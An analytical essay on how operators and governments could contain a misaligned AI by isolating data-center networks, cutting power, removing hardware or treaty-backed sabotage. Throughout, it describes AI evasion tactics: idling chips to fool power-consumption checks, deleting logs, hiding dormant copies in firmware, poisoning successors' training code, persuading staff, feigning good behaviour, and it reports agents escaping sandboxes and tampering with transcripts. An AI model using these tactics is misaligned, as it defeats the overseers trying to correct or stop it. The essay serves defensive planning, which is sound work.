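Some clusters depend on other sites. The software that assigns jobs may run elsewhere, or machines may have to contact a distant login server before they start new work. Meta's *10x backbone* (2025) describes the company's work to extend AI clusters across several data centers. Isolating one of those data centers would interrupt any training run that spanned them, but an AI system that controlled the local machines could presumably start a smaller run on the chips it still had.

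Facebook accidentally disconnected its own data centers on October 4, 2021. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) explains that commands from routine maintenance disrupted the routers that carry traffic between the company's data centers, and its services stopped for about six hours. The buildings kept their power. Data Center Frontier's *Facebook* quotes Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure, as saying that power use at individual data centers dipped "in the range of tens of megawatts". Presumably the machines stayed on but did much less work because users' requests no longer reached them.

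A misaligned AI would not run out of work in this way, since it could set its own tasks. Operators can therefore use power consumption as a rough test. If a cluster that normally serves customers loses all of them and its power use barely falls, something inside is probably still using the chips. The test is less useful on a cluster that was training a model. A system that expected the test could evade it by leaving most of the chips idle, though it would then get less done.

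### What a system could do inside

| Activity | What the system needs | Whether it matters while the cut holds |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A few chips | Very little, unless somebody acts on the plan |
| Training and research | Many chips, data, and control of the job software | Indirectly: a more capable system is better at finding gaps and hiding copies |
| Damaging data or equipment | Administrator rights, or access to power and cooling controls | Yes, though most of the damage stays on site |
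| Influencing staff | Somebody who reads its output | Yes, because staff can end the cut |
| Leaving material for people to carry out | The ability to write to disks, code or reports | Only when the material leaves the building |

Planning takes the fewest resources. If each copy of a model with a terabyte of weights runs on 16 H100 chips, a cluster of 100,000 chips could run more than 6,000 copies. All of them could plan what to do when the connection returns, though their plans would affect nobody outside the cluster until then.

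A system with administrator rights can easily delete research files, local backups and the logs investigators would want. An operator that keeps recent backups at another site would lose only some work and some evidence. Damaging equipment is harder but possible, most obviously through the building's cooling and power controls. A system that controls only the job software may also be able to damage equipment, because it can start and stop a hundred thousand chips at once. Janardhan warned that suddenly reversing a dip in power use of tens of megawatts could endanger "everything from electrical systems to caches", and an AI could cause such swings deliberately and repeatedly.

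Swings like these at a site that draws a gigawatt might also disturb the public grid. Cutting the network connection does not prevent this, because the power line stays connected. Operators can reduce the danger with protective equipment that limits how fast the load can change and that no software on site can reconfigure.

For an ordinary AI cluster, the remaining risk seems tolerable. The owner might lose expensive machines, but people outside would be fairly safe. The risk would not be tolerable if the same internal network also connected to a biology laboratory, a robot factory or a hospital's equipment. Whoever plans the isolation has to know what else is on that network and separate it beforehand.

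### How far the system could improve itself

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from a METR study of Anthropic, described in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). A small team spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026. They reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

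The estimate is imprecise. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. For an isolated cluster, that analysis matters most, because cutting the network connection creates bottlenecks that Anthropic did not have.

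One of these is human help. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent in March. People were more closely involved in the rest. An isolated system would have to do that work alone or do without it, though at this rate AI may soon be able to do it without close human involvement.

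Another limit is the supply of chips, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to estimate that doubling the overall pace would at first require four to nine times as much research labor, and perhaps ten times as much by now, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. An AI might supply that labor. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. But these AI researchers would all have to share a fixed number of chips for their experiments.

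Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much credit for this reason. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing for experiments, and counting that growth separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

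software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much a cut would slow the system's research. Suppose a site has a fifth of a company's research chips, and an AI there does ten times as much research work as the company's staff did before AI helped them. Its pace would be 10^0.55 × 0.2^0.45, or about 1.7 times the company's old pace. With all the chips, it would be 3.5 times. Even 1.7 is too high, because the AI has to run on some of the same chips that its experiments need.

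The exponents may be wrong. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examined four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 and, in its baseline estimate, found that labor and computing could largely replace each other. In that case, an isolated system could make up for missing chips with more thinking. But the paper also concludes that a chip shortage could still hold back progress if new ideas have to be tested at the scale of the largest models.

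Whether progress would speed up or fade without outside inputs is a separate question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define "self-sustaining acceleration" as acceleration that continues with no growth in inputs such as human labor and training chips, which is close to an isolated cluster's situation. They write A for algorithmic efficiency (how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level), Ȧ for the rate of new improvements, and C for the capability of the AI. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Acceleration sustains itself if

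ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Here ε(Ȧ, A) measures how past improvements affect the search for new ones, and in most industries it is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The product ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) is the feedback loop, in which better algorithms make a more capable AI and that AI finds more improvements. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the sum passes 1 if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual figure, published in September 2026 before METR's assessment, is 9 percent, and they think the figure has been rising. On these numbers, an isolated cluster's research would continue but gradually slow.

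A short period of isolation would therefore give the system only a modest gain. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing needed to reach the level of GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. At that pace, five weeks of research would make training about 9 percent more efficient. At twice that pace, training would become 20 percent more efficient in five weeks and 6.5 times as efficient in a year. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more, so the system probably could not finish an entirely new frontier model in five weeks. It could still improve the existing one with extra training on particular skills.

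### What the cut denies it

Isolation cuts off new data from outside, which hurts some kinds of learning much more than others. Chan and colleagues explain that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models generating their own attempts and learning from whether those attempts succeed. In biology, a model may need slow and costly experiments in the real world. An isolated system would therefore improve mostly at things it can check on a computer, including breaking into networks, since it could build practice networks on its own servers. If only firewall settings separate it from the outside, it can spend the whole investigation practicing the skill it needs to get out.

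A system cut off from customers loses fresh examples of how people use it and opportunities to influence them. The lost revenue hurts the operator more than the system, because the operator is still paying for the electricity. Being cut off from other sites may be the most serious loss for a system trying to become more capable, since it can't add chips or join a training run that spans several buildings.

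Operators can limit self-improvement further by unplugging the cables between racks. Each rack could still run copies of the model, but the copies could no longer train a large model together.

### The argument over confining an AI

Philosophers were debating whether people could safely confine a very capable AI long before one existed. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "Oracle AI", which affects the world only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses physical and informational barriers under the name "boxing".

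The main worry was that the AI would persuade people outside to release it. An AI is useless unless somebody reads what it writes, and that person can either release it or influence somebody who can. If the AI is much better than any human at persuasion, it may eventually find a promise, threat or argument that works. Eliezer Yudkowsky tried this informally by playing the AI in typed conversations with volunteers who intended to keep it confined, and he talked three out of five into letting it out. He did not publish the conversations, and five games among acquaintances and online readers are weak evidence, although the volunteers knew what he would attempt.

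An AI is easier to guard after an emergency cut than when it is used as an oracle in one respect, because nobody needs its answers while it is isolated. Investigators can study its files and activity instead of talking to it. If the people who read its output can't reconnect the site, the AI can't get back online just by persuading one of them.

Another reply is that defenders may be able to make use of the fact that people are the weak point. Gruetzemacher builds on work by the RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who propose security based on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system could not get around. A system confined this way would have to rely more on methods such as persuasion, which have a significant chance of failing or alerting somebody. An engineer who reported a strange offer from the machine, for example, would give investigators good evidence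 about its aims.

These replies work best against an AI that openly asks for release. A subtler system might instead leave logs that point to a harmless bug, or behave so well that the original alarm looks like a mistake. Bostrom warned that a misaligned AI has good reason to cooperate while it is weak and to stop once it is strong enough, so good behavior during isolation is little evidence of how the system will behave afterward. The company is also losing money every day and wants to reconnect, so the system could get reconnected by supplying an excuse, without having to change anyone's mind.

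Bostrom also considered unusual ways an AI might escape, such as using its own circuits as a radio transmitter, and suggested metal shielding against it. Such a transmitter would probably be too slow to steal a model, since sending a terabyte of weights at 1,000 bits per second would take about 250 years. It could send a short instruction in seconds, but only if a receiver were already nearby.

### Why lifting the cut is the hard step

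Isolation can work for weeks and then fail when someone reconnects the cluster. Gruetzemacher expects a contained adversary to work against its own removal, using the same deception or persuasion that helped it break free. If it survives, it returns with knowledge from its failed attempt. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet within 48 hours of the company reopening its package store in July 2026.

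Investigators who want to reconnect the cluster have to show that nothing dangerous remains, which is much harder than finding something that does. If they think there is an even chance that the system left a dormant copy, and their scan would detect such a copy 80 percent of the time, a clean scan still leaves about a 17 percent chance that one remains. Repeating the scan adds little, because it would probably miss the same hiding place again. A clean result from an equally good scan that works differently, and whose misses are unrelated to the first scan's, would reduce the chance to about 4 percent. The detection rate may be lower than 80 percent if the system knows which tools the company uses.

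The system might also leave behind only its notes and instructions, to be run on another model once the network returns. These can fit in firmware, the built-in software that starts a server, and can survive there even if every disk is replaced.

Some of the most dangerous material on the isolated site may be the code, research results and partly trained models that the company's engineers will want back. They may carry these out on drives before the investigation ends. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. If the system wrote part of the training code or chose data for the next model, its aims could reach that model even if no copy of the old one left the building. The safest response would be to abandon everything the system could have changed and start again from backups made before it could reach them. That is hard when nobody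 knows which backups are old enough, and when AI writes most of a company's code.

If training gave the model its unwanted aims, restoring a clean backup does not remove them, because the backed-up weights have the same aims. Neutralizing the AI then means retiring the model, or retraining it and finding convincing evidence that the retraining worked.

Gruetzemacher suggests that data centers have a diagnostic "safe mode", in which machines would restart and remain until people had verified that the threat was gone. For a society-wide shutdown, replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence, but Gruetzemacher doubts anyone would do it unless the damage were close to existential. The choice is easier at a single site, where replacing the disks and reinstalling the firmware is slow and expensive but much cheaper than replacing the chips. Staff could then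 reconnect one group of machines through a single line, record its traffic on a device the machines cannot control, and wait before adding more. They should agree on the tests for reconnecting before an incident, when nobody is yet losing money.

### The case for leaving machines running

Even though an isolated system can do all this, one reason not to cut its power immediately is to preserve evidence. A server's working memory holds running programs, passwords and keys to encrypted files, and most of it disappears when the power goes off. The agents' latest notes may exist only there. Without a key, investigators might never be able to read a disk that shows where other copies of the agents are.

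Leaving the machines running can also reveal what the system is trying to do. Technicians could attach a recorder to the inside end of a disconnected line and log every address the machines try to contact. Some of those addresses might belong to a rented server or a planted program that nobody knew about, which would help find copies outside the cluster. Researchers could compare the system's behavior before and after the cut, or test whether the same misbehavior appears when the model runs on a separate, smaller machine. The developer could then learn whether training or one badly designed task caused the problem, and so whether to suspend the model everywhere.

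The system can interfere with all of this. Chan and colleagues report that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts. A system that suspects it is being watched could delete files, contact addresses chosen to mislead, or do nothing at all. Much of the useful evidence, including saved messages and logs, also survives without power, and the best records are those already stored on machines the system can't reach.

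Leaving the machines on is therefore most useful in the first hours, when investigators can use their own equipment to copy the memory of the most important servers, record attempted connections and freeze the remaining programs. After that, further running time mostly benefits the AI. Investigators can learn more about the model by running one copy on a few chips in a locked room, without keeping 100,000 chips available to it. The main exception is when the alarm now looks false, because the operator may then want to keep the site ready to restart.

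## Cutting the power instead

An isolated system can train itself, practice breaking into networks and try to influence the staff for as long as its machines have electricity. A complete power cut ends all of that and, within the site, meets two of the five conditions. The remainder is tolerable because nothing is computing, and closure matters far less because no system is running to use a forgotten modem in the cooling plant.

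Coverage, timing and duration are as hard to get right when cutting the power as when cutting the network. Copies elsewhere keep running, including any that left the data center before the cut. Weights on a disk survive without electricity, so the power has to stay off until somebody has cleaned or replaced the storage. Owners often set servers to start automatically when power returns, so an AI that had added itself to the startup programs could be running again minutes after somebody switched a breaker back on. Electricians padlock a breaker in the off position while they work on a machine, and data center operators could do the same.

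### Why the machines stay on when the grid goes off

In a typical data center, a line from the grid feeds the building's switchgear, a set of large switches that can also take power from generators. The electricity then passes through battery systems and distribution panels to the racks.

| Supply | Ordinary purpose | How long it can run the machines | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Main supply at most sites | Indefinitely | Opening a breaker at the utility's end or the site's |
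| Batteries | Covering the gap until the generators start | About 5 to 15 minutes at full load | Opening the breakers between the batteries and the racks |
| Diesel generators | Longer outages | Often one or two days on stored fuel, longer with deliveries | Stopping the engines, or opening the switchgear that joins them to the building |
| On-site power plant | Main supply at some large AI sites | As long as gas arrives | Stopping the turbines, or closing the valve on the gas pipeline |

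The battery and diesel times are typical, but sites vary considerably. Some operators install less backup for clusters that only train models, because they can restart an interrupted run from a checkpoint.

If the utility disconnects a data center from the grid, its batteries take over almost instantly and its generators usually start within seconds, so programs on the servers keep running without interruption. Data centers can also leave the grid by themselves when the voltage sags, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells technology certifications. On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared from the eastern US grid because data centers had switched to their own backup power. Colgan and colleagues likewise cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running.

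US officials already count on data centers being able to run on backup power. In July 2026 the Energy Department told East Coast data centers to use their generators during a heatwave so that households had more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, 2026). An emergency order in October let a power distributor direct large customers onto backup supplies if needed (Combs, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, 2026). The same instruction to a site with a misaligned AI would only switch the AI from grid power to backup power.

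Cutting the power could make things worse. If a system could read the building's power monitors, the switch to batteries would warn it that somebody was acting against it, while its network connection still worked. With a day's worth of generator diesel and a 1-gigabit-per-second line, it could send out a terabyte of weights ten times.

Batteries may also last much longer than their rating suggests. They usually come in separate units, each feeding part of the site. Suppose one unit can supply a megawatt for ten minutes, which is about 167 kilowatt-hours. One copy of a model with a terabyte of weights, running on 16 H100 chips, needs roughly 20 kilowatts. If the AI shut down every other machine on that unit, the battery could run the copy for about eight hours, less the time lost to the unit's own power consumption.

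A site drawing 100 megawatts from generators burns very roughly 170,000 gallons of diesel a day, or about 20 tanker loads, so police could shut it down by blocking deliveries, but they would have to wait for its tanks to empty. Stopping the engines by hand is quicker, but at two minutes per engine, four technicians would need two hours to stop 238 generators, the number in the plans for one site that serves Anthropic. Opening the switchgear would be faster still.

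### Sites with their own power plants

Some AI companies now generate their main power supply on site. xAI built a plant with as many as 35 gas turbines for its Colossus data center, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. *The AI Boom Is Stressing the Grid*, by the American environmental group NRDC, says that a proposed plant at Stargate's Abilene site could emit more than 7.8 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. To emit that much, the plant would have to run most of the time, not just during rare outages.

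Other sites may have no grid connection. Pomerantz (2026), in *Keep Data Centers On The Grid*, cites a report that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt, gas-powered, off-grid data center in West Texas. Microsoft is developing a second one, of about 2 gigawatts, with Chevron 30 miles away. If Amazon's project is fully built, its capacity will be about two-thirds of New York City's peak power demand.

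Pomerantz opposes off-grid sites mainly because they would do nothing to lower other customers' bills and would pollute heavily. Off-grid sites would also remove a way of stopping an AI, because a utility can't disconnect a site it doesn't supply. The gas pipeline's owner could close a valve instead, but that would not stop generators that run on stored diesel.

### Switching off inside the building

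The most dependable place to cut the power is between the batteries and the racks, after all the supplies have joined. Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off there for fires and electric shocks. It is usually a button near the exit that trips the breakers feeding the equipment and disconnects the batteries. It works within seconds, no matter how many generators the site has.

Some sites lack an emergency power-off button. Operators dislike these buttons because people press them by accident. Each button usually covers one room, so cutting power to a large campus requires someone at every button. When OVHcloud's data center in Strasbourg burned down in March 2021, firefighters waited about three hours for the power to be cut because the site had no master switch. Some racks also contain small batteries that can keep the servers running for a few minutes after the room loses power.

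Engineers can also switch servers off remotely, through their management controllers or through rack power strips that accept network commands. This has the same weakness as a logical network cut, because the management controller stays on whenever the server is plugged in, and an AI that had taken over the controller could turn the server back on.

An operator can cut power to only part of a site. A technician can trip the breakers for a rack or unplug a single server. Most servers have two power cords on separate feeds, so the technician must unplug both.

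Cutting power to particular servers works only if someone knows which machines the system is using and the system can't move to others. If a copy runs across two servers and a technician unplugs one, that copy stops, but the cluster's job software may start another on free machines. Axios writes that strong AI systems run across many computers, so "There's no single plug to pull." If the system may control the job software, the operator has to switch off the whole cluster.

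A cluster of 100,000 chips fills about 1,400 racks at 72 chips per rack. Ten technicians switching off the power by hand, each at one rack a minute, would need about 2 hours and 20 minutes. Emergency power-off buttons would reduce this to the time it takes people to reach the rooms.

Switching off a very large site all at once can also disturb the public grid. With cooling, Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle can probably draw around 1,350 megawatts, close to the 1,500 megawatts of demand that dropped off the grid in July 2024. AI CERTs reports that NERC, the body that oversees the grid's reliability, saw that event as a near miss. If the danger allows a short delay, the site's operator should phone the grid operator and switch off one building at a time.

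### When the government would need to force a power cut

All of this assumes that the operator cooperates. Colgan and colleagues ask what US authorities could do if it did not, and conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. They consider a moderately dangerous system that runs on identifiable hardware and that no developer can shut down. They set aside a civilizational emergency, in which people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

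In one example, a mid-sized company adapts a model for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent on leased machines in a colocation data center, alongside other tenants. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations while feeding the company false logs, and it adapts faster than the people defending against it.

In general, Colgan and colleagues expect officials to consider a forced power cut in four situations:

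- The developer is unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons.
- The developer is unable to act because the system is operating autonomously.
- The system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it.
- Nobody can agree quickly enough that the system is out of control.

If each of the four failures had an independent 10 percent chance of occurring, all four would occur together once in 10,000 incidents. Colgan and colleagues reject the assumption of independence because a capable system can cause these failures itself, and a hostile one would try to cause all four at once. It might deceive or threaten the people who would order the shutdown, or compromise the computers that would carry it out.

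They then identify five failure modes that could undermine a shutdown order. For example, officials might not know where the agent's machines are, or backup power could keep those machines running after the grid connection is cut. It might also be unclear which laws apply and which institutions would have to act.

Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) calls the problem primarily legal. Grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility, and lawmakers did not write them for a danger that starts in one computing facility and reaches people thousands of miles away. The authorities might eventually get a court order, but the agent could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime. The agent in the Brown scenario has already had several weeks, long enough to send out its weights even over a slow connection.

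This is a strong argument against relying on the utility, but a much weaker one against power cuts in general. A colocation operator that agrees to switch off a tenant's racks can do so without invoking electricity law, though its contract with the tenant may matter. If the operator refuses, Colgan and colleagues consider going to court the realistic option and cutting grid power a weak backup at best. A court order would also be more effective if directed at the operator instead of the utility, because the operator controls the breakers between the batteries and the racks.

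### What the kill-switch bills leave out

According to Colgan and colleagues, current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. The best known is the *AI Kill Switch Act*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, and that Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Feldgoise and colleagues also cite a Senate bill, another House bill and an executive order that California's governor issued in September.

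The criticism applies only partly to Lieu's bill. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would decide whether to order a slowdown or shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. But the bill also partly addresses how to carry out such an order, by requiring companies to keep a working way to stop their systems. A company that defied an emergency order could have to pay up to $20 million a day.

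These provisions would help least in the Brown scenario. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and it covers an operator offering one to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A mid-sized firm probably wouldn't be covered. The developer might be, but it doesn't control the firm's agent, and fines wouldn't help it switch off machines it can't reach.

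The bill's definitions leave another gap because they cover only systems that a company offers to others and incidents that happen outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast points out. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, while the first containment measures came 12 days after OpenAI's agents found their new way out.

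Legislators could address how to cut a data center's power at fairly low cost. They could require large sites to have a tested shutoff switch between the batteries and the racks, and to give officials the phone number of someone who can use it at any hour. They could also protect operators from lawsuits by their tenants if they obeyed an emergency order in good faith.

### How the two measures compare

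| | Isolating the network | Cutting power inside the building | Opening the grid connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes through settings, longer to reach every cable | Seconds with an emergency button, hours rack by rack | Days or more if a court has to order it, plus the time the backup lasts |
| People needed | One engineer for a logical cut, a technician in each cable room for a physical one | Somebody in each computer room | Utility staff, and probably a judge |
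| Reversibility | Quick, once the system is gone | Hours or days to restart a large cluster, with some failed parts | Quick, since the machines may never have stopped |
| Lost evidence | None from the cut itself, but the system can delete records | Whatever was in working memory | None while the backup lasts |
| Harm to other customers | They lose access to the site | They lose access and any unsaved work | Little at first, then the same as a power cut |

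Customers lose the service whether the operator isolates the data center or cuts its power, so they may care less than the operator about which it chooses. A power cut does more damage because it interrupts work, slows recovery and can leave some hardware unable to restart. In a shared building, the operator can spare other tenants most of the harm by isolating or switching off only the suspect tenant's racks.

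Reversibility matters mainly because it affects how early an operator will act. An operator weighing the costs should act once

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, H is the harm the measure would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of the measure. Suppose either measure would prevent $200 million of harm, a short isolation costs $2 million, and a full power cut costs $20 million. The operator should isolate the site once the chance of a real attack passes 1 percent, but wait for 10 percent before cutting the power. Early signs are often ambiguous, so an operator might spend hours between those two levels of suspicion, and a copy could leave during that time. A company that counts only its own losses, and not the harm to outsiders, will wait longer in both cases.

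### Which to do first

Isolating the network before cutting the power lets an operator act sooner and on weaker evidence. It also preserves the evidence in working memory and lets service resume quickly after a false alarm.

The main argument for cutting the power first is that a power cut is easier to verify than network isolation. An operator can never be sure that the list of network paths is complete, but a meter on the line to the racks shows whether they are drawing electricity, and someone in the room can hear the fans stop. An emergency power-off also gives the system no warning. After a network cut, the system can detect the change and delete logs or hide a dormant copy in the time it has left. Cutting the power at the grid connection loses this advantage because the system keeps running on backup power.

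The evidence in memory is worth the delay only if somebody can collect it. An operator with trained people and equipment on site might copy the most important servers' memory within an hour or two. If the nearest specialists are a day away, the system has a day to tamper with the evidence, and the operator would probably do better to switch off the machines and examine the disks.

For an ordinary AI cluster, the better default is to isolate the network first and cut the power within hours. The power should be cut first if the system can operate dangerous equipment on the internal network, or if large amounts of data are leaving and nobody can find the line carrying them. An operator who is unsure which to do first can send one crew to the cable rooms and another to the power-off buttons at the same time. If the first crew hasn't confirmed within 15 minutes that every known line is unplugged,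 the second crew presses the buttons.

In the Brown scenario, the colocation operator can probably cut either the firm's power or its network connection quickly, because it supplies the power and controls the room where tenants' lines meet the carriers'. Neither measure need affect the other tenants, so the choice depends mostly on preserving evidence. Nobody has a complete list of the accounts the agent has created at utilities, hospitals and the other organizations. The memory of the leased machines may be the closest thing to one, and cutting the power would erase it. The operator should therefore unplug the firm's lines, have specialists copy the memory, and then trip the breakers, all on the same day.

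That plan needs the firm's help because the firm holds the passwords to its servers. The firm may well hesitate, since its logs show nothing wrong. If it refuses, or nobody can reach it, the operator probably can't access the memory, so it gains little by leaving the machines on. The operator should then cut the power to those racks at once and keep the disks for investigators.

Cutting the building's grid connection would be the worst choice. The whole building would switch to its generators, and the agent would keep its access to the hospitals and utilities until the diesel ran out a day or two later. Every other tenant would then lose power too.

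## Removing or destroying the hardware

A power cut lasts only as long as the people who control the breakers keep them open. Removing a site's chips or destroying the building lasts without anyone's continued cooperation. Once the chips are gone, an operator that is losing money can't switch them back on, and an AI can't persuade anyone to. Outsiders can also take these measures against an operator that refuses to act, though they may need a court order or military force.

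Like isolation and power cuts, physical measures generally work only on hardware that somebody has located.

| Measure | What the system loses | What may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Removing storage | Weights, notes and logs on the site's drives | Instructions hidden in firmware, and chips that can run any model |
| Removing chips or permanently disabling them | The computing power to train or run a model there | Weights on the drives, which will run on other chips |
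| Destroying a building | Most of its chips and drives | Individual drives, and equipment in neighboring buildings |
| Electromagnetic pulse over a wide area | Some unshielded electronics, and probably much of the power grid | Shielded machines with their own power supply |

Whether to remove the drives or the chips depends on who is acting. A company that wants to use its site again should replace the drives and keep the chips, which are far more expensive. A government that distrusts the company would want to remove the chips, because the company could buy new drives and might have another copy of the weights.

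Removing the hardware is slow, so the operator would need to isolate the site and cut its power first. If ten crews each dismantled one rack an hour, clearing the 1,400 racks of a 100,000-chip cluster would take almost six days. Physical measures would be much faster if they were built into the data center. One proposal, Guillotine, would install fail-safes such as machinery that disconnects the network cables or floods the building if an AI defeats the software defenses (abstract reproduced in Schneier 2025, *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*).

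### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

In early March 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company. According to *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (Bloomberg, 2026), drones directly hit two in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged the third, in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

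AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate data centers that can take over from one another. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes knocked out two of the three UAE zones at once and impaired one in Bahrain. Customers whose recovery plans relied on another zone in the same region had large outages. At the end of April, AWS still listed 37 UAE services as disrupted and expected recovery to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

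The Bahrain region went completely offline in April, when a second zone failed. AWS said in September that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

The strikes kept some machines out of service for more than six months without any cooperation from Amazon. But by then most customers had resumed work in other regions, which AWS, quoted by Haranas, says they did by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. A misaligned AI could survive in the same two ways, through a copy it already had elsewhere or by sending its weights out after the first strike. An attacker would therefore need to isolate the site before striking. Without the operator's help,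 that would mean getting every carrier to disconnect its lines.

The permanent data losses also do not prove that the data was destroyed. AWS said it could not restore its customers' access, but some drives in the wreckage may still be readable. Anyone who wanted to be sure that no copy of a model's weights remained would have to find the drives and check them.

### A treaty that allows destruction as a last resort

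*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs, restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, and monitor AI chips.

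Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to place every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips in a facility it had declared to the coalition. Large data centers could stay where they were, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips. This requirement is partly meant to make the chips easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. If inspectors could not verify what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. The draft also allows for on-chip mechanisms that would let the coalition disable the chips remotely.

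Countries could destroy chips only under oversight, presumably because a country might hide chips and claim to have scrapped them. A broken or surplus chip would count as working until the coalition had certified its destruction. A similar rule for drives would be useful after an incident with a misaligned AI, because one missing drive could hold a complete copy of the AI.

Scher and colleagues also considered destroying all existing AI chips and the capacity to manufacture more. A country that wanted to build superintelligence might then need a decade or longer to create the necessary infrastructure, which would give others time to intervene. They decided against it because they think inspectors can track chips and verify their use, and because leaving the chips intact would let people keep the benefits of existing AI.

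If a government or company worked toward superintelligence anyway, any member country could sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware. Except in an emergency, the member country would first have to try other methods, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

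An executive council would review each attack, but this safeguard looks weak against the most powerful members. The council would initially consist of the United States and China and act only by consensus, so either country could presumably block a finding that its own attack had been unjustified.

The treaty would do less about a misaligned AI that already existed. Scher and colleagues designed it mainly to prevent dangerous training, and they say controlling the use of a dangerous model after training would require more invasive measures. A cluster just small enough to avoid having to be declared could run one copy of a model with a terabyte of weights. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have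 the political will for such a treaty.

### Sabotage between rival states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to disable each other's most threatening AI projects even without a treaty. A state would have a reason to attack if it feared that a rival would use a much more powerful AI to dominate it, or that the rival would lose control of the AI. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No state tries to race far ahead, because each expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

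A state could begin by spying on a developer, then covertly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often. After that, it could launch open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them. The next step would be physical strikes on those targets, and the last would be wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues consider physical strikes "likely unnecessary" and want states to avoid them by preparing better cyberattacks.

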